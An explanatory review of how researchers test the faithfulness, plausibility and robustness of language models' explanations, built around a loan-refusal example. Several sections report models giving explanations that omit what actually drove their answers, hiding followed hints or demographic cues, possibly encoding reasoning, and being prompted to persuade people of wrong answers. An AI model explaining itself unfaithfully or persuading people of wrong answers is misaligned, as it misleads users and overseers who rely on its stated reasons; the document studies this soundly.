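# Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness: the inconsistent evaluation of language models' explanations

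## What do faithfulness, plausibility and robustness mean for a model's explanation?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. It can answer a question and give a reason for its answer in a few sentences, which researchers call a natural-language explanation. A doctor may need such an explanation to check whether a suggested diagnosis rests on the right symptoms, and a developer may want one to find out why a system keeps making the same mistake. However, a model can produce a sensible-sounding reason whether or not that reason affected its answer.

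Researchers judge explanations mainly by three properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable the explanation seems to people. Robustness is how much an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. One applicant earns £24,000 a year and has debts of £9,000. The model refuses the loan, and its explanation is that the debts are too high for the income. Someone at the bank then resubmits the application with only the postcode changed, and the model approves it.

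The explanation for the refusal is plausible because most people would accept it. The debts come to 37.5% of a year's income, and lenders do turn people down over debt. But the explanation leaves out a cause, since changing the postcode alone turned the refusal into an approval. The model may still produce the same sentence every time the bank submits the original form, so the explanation could be very consistent and still omit the postcode.

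US law requires a lender that turns an applicant down to send a notice with its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of the rule, under which those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, which they could hardly do if a lender were free to cite debt to hide its real reason. The invented refusal would fall short of this standard if the postcode counts as a principal reason.

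### Explanations in prose

Much of the early work on natural-language explanations used a reading task. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, paid people to write explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence has an adult holding a stick and the second has an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Workers first marked the words they thought essential, then wrote an explanation that had to use at least half of those words and some others, because Camburu and colleagues believed that a correct explanation has to spell out the link between the key words.

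For some years, the usual kind of explanation was a highlight explanation, which marks the parts of the input that mattered most to the model or gives every word a score. For the loan, it might consist of the two figures, £24,000 and £9,000. It could not express that one is too high for the other, but a prose explanation could. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) notes that prose can also include background knowledge that the model used but that appears nowhere in the question.

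Highlights do have one large advantage, which is that they are easy to test. Delete the highlighted words, and the model's confidence in its answer should fall. Keep only the highlighted words, and its confidence should hold up. If s(x) is the model's score for its original answer on the input x, and R is the set of highlighted words, the two standard measures are:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), which should be large;
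- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), which should be small.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explains why these tests do not work on prose explanations. The sentence about the applicant's debts is not part of the application, so researchers cannot delete it from the application and see what changes. They have had to change other things instead, such as a detail of the question or the reasoning text itself.

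Prose explanations also differ in when the model writes them. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, and researchers first asked models for it because it improved their results on problems that take several steps. Written as probabilities, with x for the question, y for the answer, z for a post-hoc explanation and r for a chain of thought, the two orders are:

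- post-hoc explanation: the model draws y from p(y | x), then z from p(z | x, y);
- chain of thought: the model draws r from p(r | x), then y from p(y | x, r).

The order matters because text that comes after an answer cannot have influenced it, while text that comes before it at least might have.

Camburu and colleagues tried putting the label before the explanation and after it, with networks that were tiny by present standards. The network that gave its label first labelled correctly about 84% of the time, and the ones that explained first did so about 82% of the time. But in a hand-graded sample, about 35% of the explanations that followed a label were correct, compared with 50% or 64% (depending on the design) of those that came first. The comparison somewhat favours explaining first, since the researchers had tuned the label-first network for accuracy alone. The graders checked whether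 an explanation was right about the two sentences, not whether it described what the network had done.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most later work takes its definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Many of the papers they surveyed confused the two or did not specify which one they were testing. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was dangerous. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

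Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people should not judge faithfulness. If a person understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was true to it, nobody would need the explanation. People can only report whether the explanation convinces them, which is a measure of plausibility. A panel of experienced loan officers might give the explanation for the refusal top marks, but their marks wouldn't show whether the model had used the postcode.

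Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is much simpler than the process it describes, so it must lose information and will fail to match that process on some inputs. A thorough enough search will therefore find a counterexample. They thought it was unproductive to declare methods unfaithful on such grounds, and called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They proposed asking how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For example, the bank's model might weigh only debt and income in most of the country but also use the postcode in a few districts. The bank's stock sentence would then describe most refusals well but some badly.

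This definition doesn't settle how to read the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues, whose own analysis covers highlights and feature scores, argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement that leaves the choice of reading open. In the loan example, "The debts are too high for the income" could mean that lower debts would have brought an approval, which may well be true. It could also mean that the model refuses every application with these debts and this income, whatever else is on the form. That is false, because the model approved the same figures at another address. The explanation would therefore pass a test built on the first reading and fail one built on the second, even with no mistake in either test.

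Definitions of faithfulness can also differ on whether the explanation must help produce the answer. Siegel and colleagues distinguish "explanatory" from "causal" faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision, which a post-hoc explanation can also do. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the reasoning text, so the text must come before the answer.

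Suppose the bank's model writes its sentence about debts before it decides. An experimenter rewrites the sentence so that the debts are modest, and the model now approves the loan. The decision depended on the text, but the text still didn't mention the postcode. So even when a decision depends on an explanation, the explanation may not give a reader the model's reasons. Siegel and colleagues add that a model might come to use words in ways that people do not, even as a hidden code. Its answer would then depend on the text, but a reader would learn little from the text's ordinary meaning. A capable model's answer may also not depend on its written reasoning simply because the question is easy enough to answer without it. This could not happen in the explain-first design of Camburu and colleagues, because the network that chose the label received only the explanation. A model that writes a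 chain of thought still has the whole question available when it answers, so it can reach the answer without using the reasoning.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The loan explanation does badly by that standard here, since a reader who believed it would wrongly expect a second refusal at the new postcode. But it might do quite well over a few hundred applications in which only the debts vary.

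### Robustness

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave an early definition of robustness for explanations, namely that similar inputs should lead to similar explanations. They were working with numerical feature scores, so they could put a number on it. For an input x, they searched nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

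where f(x) is the list of scores that explains the model's output on x. A large value means that a small step in the input can produce a big jump in the explanation. Prose offers no such obvious ruler. Two sentences can share most of their words and give opposite reasons, or share almost none and give the same one. The word "robustness" has also picked up other uses, among them agreement between explanations that a model gives under different prompts.

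Robustness is linked to faithfulness, which partly explains why people confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many studies rely on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. If that holds, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs cannot be faithful. But consistent explanations are not necessarily faithful. A model that attached the sentence about debts to every refusal would always pass a consistency test, even though the explanation would be wrong whenever the refusal had another cause.

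The phrase "changes that should not matter" also involves a judgement. The bank may feel strongly that a postcode should not matter to a loan, but it does matter to this model, and when changing it flips the decision, a faithful explanation ought to change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model it explains is not, and answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see every influence, including the erratic ones, while someone trying to learn about lending in general would do better with only the stable factors. The bank's auditor has to find out that the postcode affects the decision, so the first purpose is surely the relevant one.

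### Validity and reliability

Researchers can't observe any of the three properties directly. Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary into computer science. Socioeconomic status, unlike height, can't be observed, so researchers use something observable, such as income, to stand in for it. Doing so always requires an assumption, in this case that income reflects status. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than income alone would suggest.

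Any such procedure can be judged on its reliability and validity. It is reliable if it gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though the teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A procedure is valid if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that needs several kinds of evidence.

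Agreement between two measures is one kind of evidence, though it can mislead. For example, risk scores that use arrests to stand in for crimes tend to agree with each other, but they all miss the crimes that led to no arrest.

Reliability, which is easily confused with robustness, is a property of the test rather than of the explanation. A test that counted an explanation as faithful whenever it referred to a figure on the application form would give the explanation of the loan refusal the same score every time, so it would be perfectly reliable but useless. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) stresses a further complication, which is that the same language model can give different answers and explanations to an identical question from one run to the next. A change in score may therefore come from a flaw in the test or from a real change in what the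 model did.

Validity is especially hard to establish for tests of faithfulness. Sun notes that nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so every test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies may measure different aspects of faithfulness. Other evaluations of language models also have problems with validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

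Papers therefore use the same names, "faithfulness", "plausibility" and "robustness", for scores produced by different procedures. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that definitions of faithfulness were often unique to a single paper, and Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, still found no agreed way to measure it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, changed only the scorer and got faithfulness rates from 69.7% to 82.6% for the same model outputs. Plausibility may mean a rating from readers in one study and resemblance to a human-written explanation in another. If one paper gives a model a faithfulness score of 60% and another paper gives a different model 80%, a reader cannot tell from the numbers which model's explanations are more faithful.

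## How is plausibility measured, and whose judgement counts?

Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, comparing explanations with ones that people have written, or having another language model do the rating. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, used all three methods to study quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. They called only the comparison with human-written explanations "plausibility". People and language models instead rated "trustworthiness" and "coherence", and their ratings showed no statistically significant correlation with each other.

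### Ratings by people

In a typical rating study, people read a question, an answer and an explanation, then rate their agreement with a statement such as "I am satisfied with the explanation" from 1 to 5. Researchers average the ratings and often report how much the raters agreed with each other, for instance using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

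Agreement between raters varies widely across studies. Wang and colleagues had 48 native English speakers rate explanations about sentence pairs from Camburu and colleagues' e-SNLI collection, and got an alpha of 0.71. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked 216 people about explanations of film recommendations, and alpha ranged from 0.043 to 0.111 depending on the group. Agreement may have been lower there because films are a matter of taste and the participants also had to judge recommendations made for somebody else.

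Three studies have tested how people react when an explanation supports a wrong answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and picked a wrong answer to each that was only slightly worse than the right one. They told language models to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct. Three paid online raters per explanation scored how convincing the answer was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5. The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

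All three rises were statistically significant, but the starting scores differ by up to 0.78, which is more than GPT-4's whole gain. Raters gave those scores before they saw any explanation, so it should hardly have mattered which model was going to write it. Some groups of raters were probably more generous than others. GPT-4's gain is still decent evidence that its explanations persuaded people, but it would be unsafe to conclude that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the other two models.

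Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, also tested right answers and opposing arguments, which makes their results easier to interpret. They drew 100 questions from two collections, Social IQA (social situations) and CommonsenseQA (general common sense), and used the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. Five people then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. Palta and colleagues compared these 3,000 ratings with those from an earlier study, in which people rated the same answers without reading any argument.

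| Questions | Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | Right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 |
| Social IQA | Wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | Right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 |
| CommonsenseQA | Wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, but lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt that an answer is obvious when they see someone defend it. Together, the two effects cut the gap between right and wrong answers by more than 40% in both collections. Arguments against wrong answers pushed their ratings even lower, so a tendency for any extra text to move ratings towards the middle of the scale can't fully explain the results. The evidence is weaker for Social IQA, where the overall change in ratings after a supporting argument narrowly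 missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.069).

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured trust instead. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions from a range of subjects, 10 with a right answer and 30 with a wrong one. Every answer came with a short explanation written by Llama 3.3 70B. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on, such as the explanation or their own knowledge. In the roughly 65% of cases where they cited the explanation, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, and the difference was not significant.

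This result is less alarming than it looks. Across all the questions, right answers scored 0.37 higher than wrong ones, and the gap was 1.29 where people relied on their own knowledge. People who spotted an error had good reason to say they relied on their own knowledge, so those who said they relied on the explanation were probably mostly people who had not spotted an error. Fan and colleagues also excluded the explanations that looked least trustworthy and had no condition without an explanation. Their study therefore shows that people often trust wrong answers that come with explanations, but not how much the explanations added to that trust.

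### What the raters were rating

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite all three studies as examples of human ratings of plausibility, but the studies asked people about the answer, not how plausible the explanation was. Ajwani and colleagues asked how convincing the answer was, Palta and colleagues how likely it was, and Fan and colleagues how far people would rely on it.

Plausibility is distinct from factual correctness, usefulness and trust. In the refused loan example, the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high for their income is plausible if readers accept it as a reason. It is factually correct if the applicant owes £9,000 on an income of £24,000 and that is a lot to owe. It is useful if it helps someone with a task, such as noticing a bad decision. Trust concerns whether the reader will rely on the decision itself.

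In the film study, explanations did not have to be factually correct for people to find them plausible. Wardatzky and colleagues had a model write some explanations without telling it what the viewer liked or had watched, or how the recommendation came about, so anything it wrote about these was invented. One set of these explanations got the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5. The lowest, 3.12, went to short explanations based on the actual chain of links in the film database that had produced the recommendation. People may have preferred the invented explanations for their detail, since longer explanations tended to get higher ratings.

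An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. Ajwani and colleagues' raters gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every explanation defended a wrong answer. The raters may have been right, since an explanation can be selective and still be accurate. Ajwani and colleagues had another model label the persuasion strategies in these explanations, and it labelled 79 out of 100 as using selective evidence.

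A useful explanation would make right answers look better and wrong answers look worse. The supporting arguments in the study by Palta and colleagues did the opposite, so they were persuasive but worse than useless for picking the right answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a design suited to this distinction, in which 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level maths problems, some with a justification and some without. (Explanations can also be useful for predicting what a model will do next, but researchers usually treat that as a test of faithfulness.)

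Trust depends heavily on the person. In a study by Fan and colleagues, participants who already trusted AI strongly gave the highest trust ratings of any group, 5.78 out of 7 for right answers and 4.61 for wrong ones. A high trust score may therefore reflect who took part rather than how good the explanations were.

### Similarity to explanations written by people

It is cheaper to collect human explanations once and then score every new explanation by how closely it resembles them. The human-written text is called the reference. Two common scores, BLEU and ROUGE, come from research on translation and summarisation and count shared words. The simplest version of ROUGE is

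ROUGE-1 = 2m / (c + r),

where c is the number of words in the model's explanation, r is the number in the reference, and m is the number of words that match. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises explanations that are shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference for the loan refusal is "The debts are too high for the income." One model generates "This applicant already owes more than someone on £24,000 can repay." This makes the same point but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 on both ROUGE-1 and BLEU. Another model generates "The debts are not too high for the income." This contradicts the reference, but its nine words include all eight of the reference's, so it scores 16/17, or 0.94, on ROUGE-1 and about 0.60 on BLEU.

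Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings instead. A model turns each explanation into a long list of numbers, u for one and v for the other, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between u and v, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This measure would give the reworded explanation some credit, although the sentence with "not" in it might still score high because it is about the same things. BARTScore, which Wang and colleagues used, also goes beyond counting words by using a language model to score how well the texts match in both directions.

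A convincing explanation may not resemble the reference at all, and better measures of similarity don't solve this problem. A reader might readily accept that the bank refused the loan because the applicant had just started a new job, but this explanation would score badly against a reference about debts. People found GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers persuasive, but those arguments would probably score badly against human explanations of the right answers.

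For highlight explanations, comparison with a person works much better. If H is the set of words that a person marked and M is the set that the model marked, the usual measures are:

- intersection over union = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|;
- token F1 = 2|H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|).

If a loan officer marks two figures on a form, £24,000 and £9,000, and the model marks £9,000 and the postcode, they share one of the three marked words. Intersection over union is 1/3 and token F1 is 1/2. These scores are meaningful because both chose from the words on the same form. Prose explanations, however, can use any words in any order, and a small word like "not" can reverse their meaning. Applying token F1 to prose amounts to computing ROUGE-1, and it fails in the same ways.

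### Ratings by language models

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's text. It needs no reference explanation and can rate thousands of explanations at a much lower cost than human raters, but its ratings may not match theirs.

Wardatzky and colleagues compared 14 LLM judges with their 216 participants on the film explanations, using the same six statements. Grok 4.1 Fast matched the participants most closely, with an alpha of 0.446 and a Kendall's tau of 0.409. Tau is 1 if two raters rank the explanations identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. These figures would usually count as mediocre, but they are higher than the participants' agreement with each other, which had an average tau between 0.077 and 0.240. A judge can match people better than people match each other if it is compared with their average ratings, because averaging removes much of the individual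 variation. The judges agreed more with each other than with people, with an average tau of 0.662. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern, so agreement among judges is not good evidence that they can replace people.

How well LLM judges agree with people also depends on what they rate. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) tested explanations of software failures on 12 people and found that LLM judges matched them well on whether an explanation gave the cause and suggested an action, but poorly on whether it was brief enough, a question on which the people were never unanimous. Fan and colleagues report very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.823, where 1 is perfect) between an LLM judge and manual quality ratings of 756 explanations. However, those ratings came from checks made before the study, not from the participants whose trust it aimed to predict. *ACORN* (2024), which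 covers 3,500 explanations of commonsense answers, concludes that an LLM's labels are not random but do not fully match human judgements.

LLM judges are also easier to sway than people, at least on commonsense questions. When Palta and colleagues repeated their experiment with 17 language models, supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, depending on the questions and the group of models. This is about twice the rise among people. A judge of plausibility should respond to convincing arguments, as people do, but one that responds twice as strongly will overstate how convincing people find them.

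Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied judges that check an answer against an image. Without an explanation, 14 such judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers and 76.7% of right ones on average. With a short justification, they accepted 70.3% and 87.4%. The judges accepted more answers of both kinds but were no better at telling right from wrong. Generic text that gave no specific support for the answer did not have this effect, which suggests that the content of the explanations mattered. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the effect in the main test.

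### Expertise and variation

Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that researchers who measure plausibility ignore the expertise of the people who judge it. The technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis may impress a layperson, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that comparing an explanation with a single reference hides legitimate variation. For example, two people may read the same post differently when they decide whether it is hate speech, and give different but equally reasonable explanations.

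One reply is that ratings still directly measure how readers receive an explanation. If a layperson finds a bad explanation convincing, their rating is accurate because the explanation did convince them. If the bank writes its explanations for applicants, it should ask applicants to rate them.

This reply answers the complaint about expertise only in part, because ratings from one group may not hold for another. In the study by Fan and colleagues, participants with a bachelor's degree trusted wrong answers 0.56 points less than right ones, compared with only 0.19 points less among those with less education. Education is not the same as expertise, but question difficulty had a similar effect. Participants trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones on easy questions, but 0.20 points more on hard questions. A plausibility score therefore means little unless the paper reports who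 the raters were and how much they knew about the subject.

Using experts for everything also has problems. A doctor who rejects an explanation because it contains an invented fact is judging factual correctness as well as plausibility, so the score mixes the two. Experts are also hard to replace with LLM judges. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with a legal expert on highlighted passages from 30 human rights cases. Agreement reached a kappa of between 0.2 and 0.4 at best, and there were too few documents for a reliable estimate. Even an expert's approval does not show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

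The reply works better against the complaint about variation, which concerns the use of reference explanations. Raters can give high marks to both an explanation about debts and one about a new job without anyone deciding in advance which reason is the right one. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest allowing for several valid explanations, which would also help, but no list of references will cover everything a reader might accept.

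However, averaging ratings can also hide variation. If half the raters give an explanation 5 and the other half give it 2, the average is 3.5, the same as if half had given it 4 and half 3. When agreement is as low as it was in the film study, readers need to see the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

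## How do tests that change the question measure faithfulness?

Changing the postcode on the loan form exposed a cause that the explanation of the refusal had left out. Researchers test faithfulness in the same way. They change something in the question, see what happens to the answer, and compare the result with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. This doesn't require looking inside the model, and it works for both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. Researchers have mainly inserted a word, changed a fact, planted a hint, or asked an observer to predict the model's answers to related questions.

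### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, searched for words that changed a model's answer when inserted into the question, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. In one example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model initially answered that the second sentence neither followed from nor contradicted the first. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model's answer changed to contradiction, but its explanation was that a man is not a tall person. The explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue".

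Suppose the loan form says that the applicant rents a flat. An experimenter changes this to "a coastal flat", and the model now approves the loan because "the income is high enough for the debts". This explanation fails too. If W is the inserted text, x′ is the question with W added, and e′ is the explanation the model gives for x′, then e′ fails when

answer(x′) ≠ answer(x), and e′ mentions nothing in W.

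Atanasova and colleagues tested small models that they had trained to answer and explain questions from three collections. They inserted words into the questions, trying both random adjectives and adverbs and words suggested by another model. For the model that did worst on e-SNLI, one of the collections, they found insertions that changed the answers to 67.3% of questions. The explanation left out the inserted text in 55.0% of those cases, or 37.0% of all questions. The highest share of all questions in any collection was 59.0%.

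As Atanasova and colleagues stress, these figures are not estimates of how often the models' explanations are unfaithful. The researchers were searching for failures, and would probably have found more by trying more words at more positions. The inserted word may also have changed the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the question. Atanasova and colleagues reply that the explanation should still mention the word, because adding it changed the answer. They expected such indirect effects to be rare but did not check.

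A more basic objection is that random insertions produce odd questions. A model's explanation of why it approved someone with a "joyous overdraft" may reveal little about how it explains ordinary decisions. The test also grades the model's explanation of its answer to the edited question. In the loan example, the auditor wants to know whether the explanation of the refusal is faithful, but the test grades the explanation of the approval.

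Siegel and colleagues dealt with part of the first problem by having a language model pick out the most sensible fifth of the edits. They also found two flaws in the scoring. A model could get a perfect score by copying the whole form as its explanation, since the explanation would always include the inserted word. And the test only counts edits that flip the answer. An edit that raises the probability of approval from 49% to 51% counts, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, although its effect is far larger.

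Their Correlational Counterfactual Test instead measures how far the edit shifts the model's probabilities. If P and Q are the probabilities of each possible answer before and after the edit, the shift is

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where TVD stands for total variation distance and the sum runs over all the possible answers y. For a loan, which the model either approves or refuses, this equals the change in the probability of approval, so the two edits above score 0.02 and 0.48. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many edits, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model does well if it mentions "coastal" when the word matters and leaves it out when it doesn't. Copying out the form no longer helps, because the explanation then mentions every word regardless of its effect.

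The change made a large difference to the results for Llama 2 70B, the largest model that Siegel and colleagues tested. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its explanations left out 24.1% of the words that had changed an answer, compared with 29.3% on e-SNLI. By the yes/no test, the ECQA explanations were therefore more faithful. But the correlation was only 0.083 on ECQA, compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so mentioning a word was little evidence of faithfulness.

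The correlational test still ignores what the explanation says about the word. In one example, the researchers described the horses pulling a carriage as "joyous", and the model had to judge whether the horses were scrawny. It explained that they were joyous and therefore not scrawny. This is a bad argument, but it may well accurately describe why the answer changed. The test would have given the same credit to a nonsensical sentence containing "joyous".

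The test also needs the model's probabilities, which companies do not always make available. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler version that works without them. In its comparison of 75 models, the larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every metric.

### Changing one fact at a time

The bank's auditor cares more about facts about the applicant than about stray adjectives. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations by changing whole concepts in the question, such as a person's age or gender. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the two candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still picked the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations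 cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

Matton and colleagues compare two quantities for each concept C in a question x. The first is the concept's measured effect on the answer:

CE(x, C) = the average, over alternative values c′, of D(P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x)).

Here Y is the model's answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. The second quantity, EE(x, C), is the effect that the explanations imply, calculated as the proportion of explanations that indicate C influenced the answer, across the original question and its altered versions. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

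For the loan, the results might look like this:

| Concept | Measured effect (CE) | Implied effect (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Debts | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Postcode | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Years in current job | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The correlation is only 0.11 because the explanations never cite the postcode, the concept with the largest effect. If they always cited it as well, the correlation would rise to 0.92. The auditor can also see from the table that the explanations omit the postcode, which a single score would not show.

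Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts, write the altered questions and judge which concepts each explanation cited. They collected 50 responses to each question and used a statistical model to pool information across questions, because estimates for a single question would have been unreliable. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. GPT-3.5 scored highest both times, which is surprising because it was the oldest and weakest of the three. But the scores are very uncertain. On the social bias questions, the 90% interval was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

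In one case, Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with the measurements, and the model had to say who was generally incompetent. It almost always answered that this could not be determined, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. The question was just as ambiguous without that information, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason. Wealth had a measured effect of 0.64, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. The researchers think that safety training had made the model more cautious when a question mentions social identity.

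GPT-3.5 scored fairly well on the same question (0.72), although wealth also affected its answers (0.28) and its explanations cited wealth only 2% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. A good score can therefore hide a serious omission. Claude made a similar omission on a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected its answers more than any other concept, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

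Changing a single fact can also produce an unlikely case. If an experimenter raises a loan applicant's income to £90,000 but leaves the job as part-time cleaner, the model may react to the mismatch rather than to the income. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that Matton and colleagues' method produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. Changing one fact at a time also misses combinations, such as a postcode that only matters for people who rent. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

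### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers add a cue to the question, such as a suggested answer, so they know what a complete explanation should mention. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They found that models of the time, including GPT-3.5, often followed the cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used the following steps:

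1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue to a different answer, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Have an LLM judge decide whether the chain of thought says that the cue influenced the answer. Merely repeating the cue does not count.

The result is an acknowledgement rate:

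acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the cue / all switched answers.

To run this test on the loan model, the bank could add "A senior colleague would approve this one" to 200 applications that the model had refused. If the model then approves 40 of them and cites the note as a reason in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The 160 applications it still refuses are not counted. The test does not directly show whether the model's explanations leave out the influence of the postcode, but a model that leaves out one influence may well leave out others.

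Chua and Evans focused mainly on reasoning models, those trained to work through problems at length before answering. When the professor's opinion changed its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. But R1's rate was only 25% when the cue was a black square next to one of the options, and 6% when the researchers inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it. When a user asked "Are you sure?", all the models acknowledged the influence occasionally at most. An acknowledgement rate for one cue therefore doesn't measure a model's faithfulness in general.

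In a larger study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, added six kinds of hint to questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, R1 disclosed using the hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. For potentially harmful hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 29% and 20%.

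The 39% covers only the cases in which R1 used a hint, across all six kinds of hint, and is corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. It does not mean that 39% of R1's explanations are faithful, or that the other 61% contain something false.

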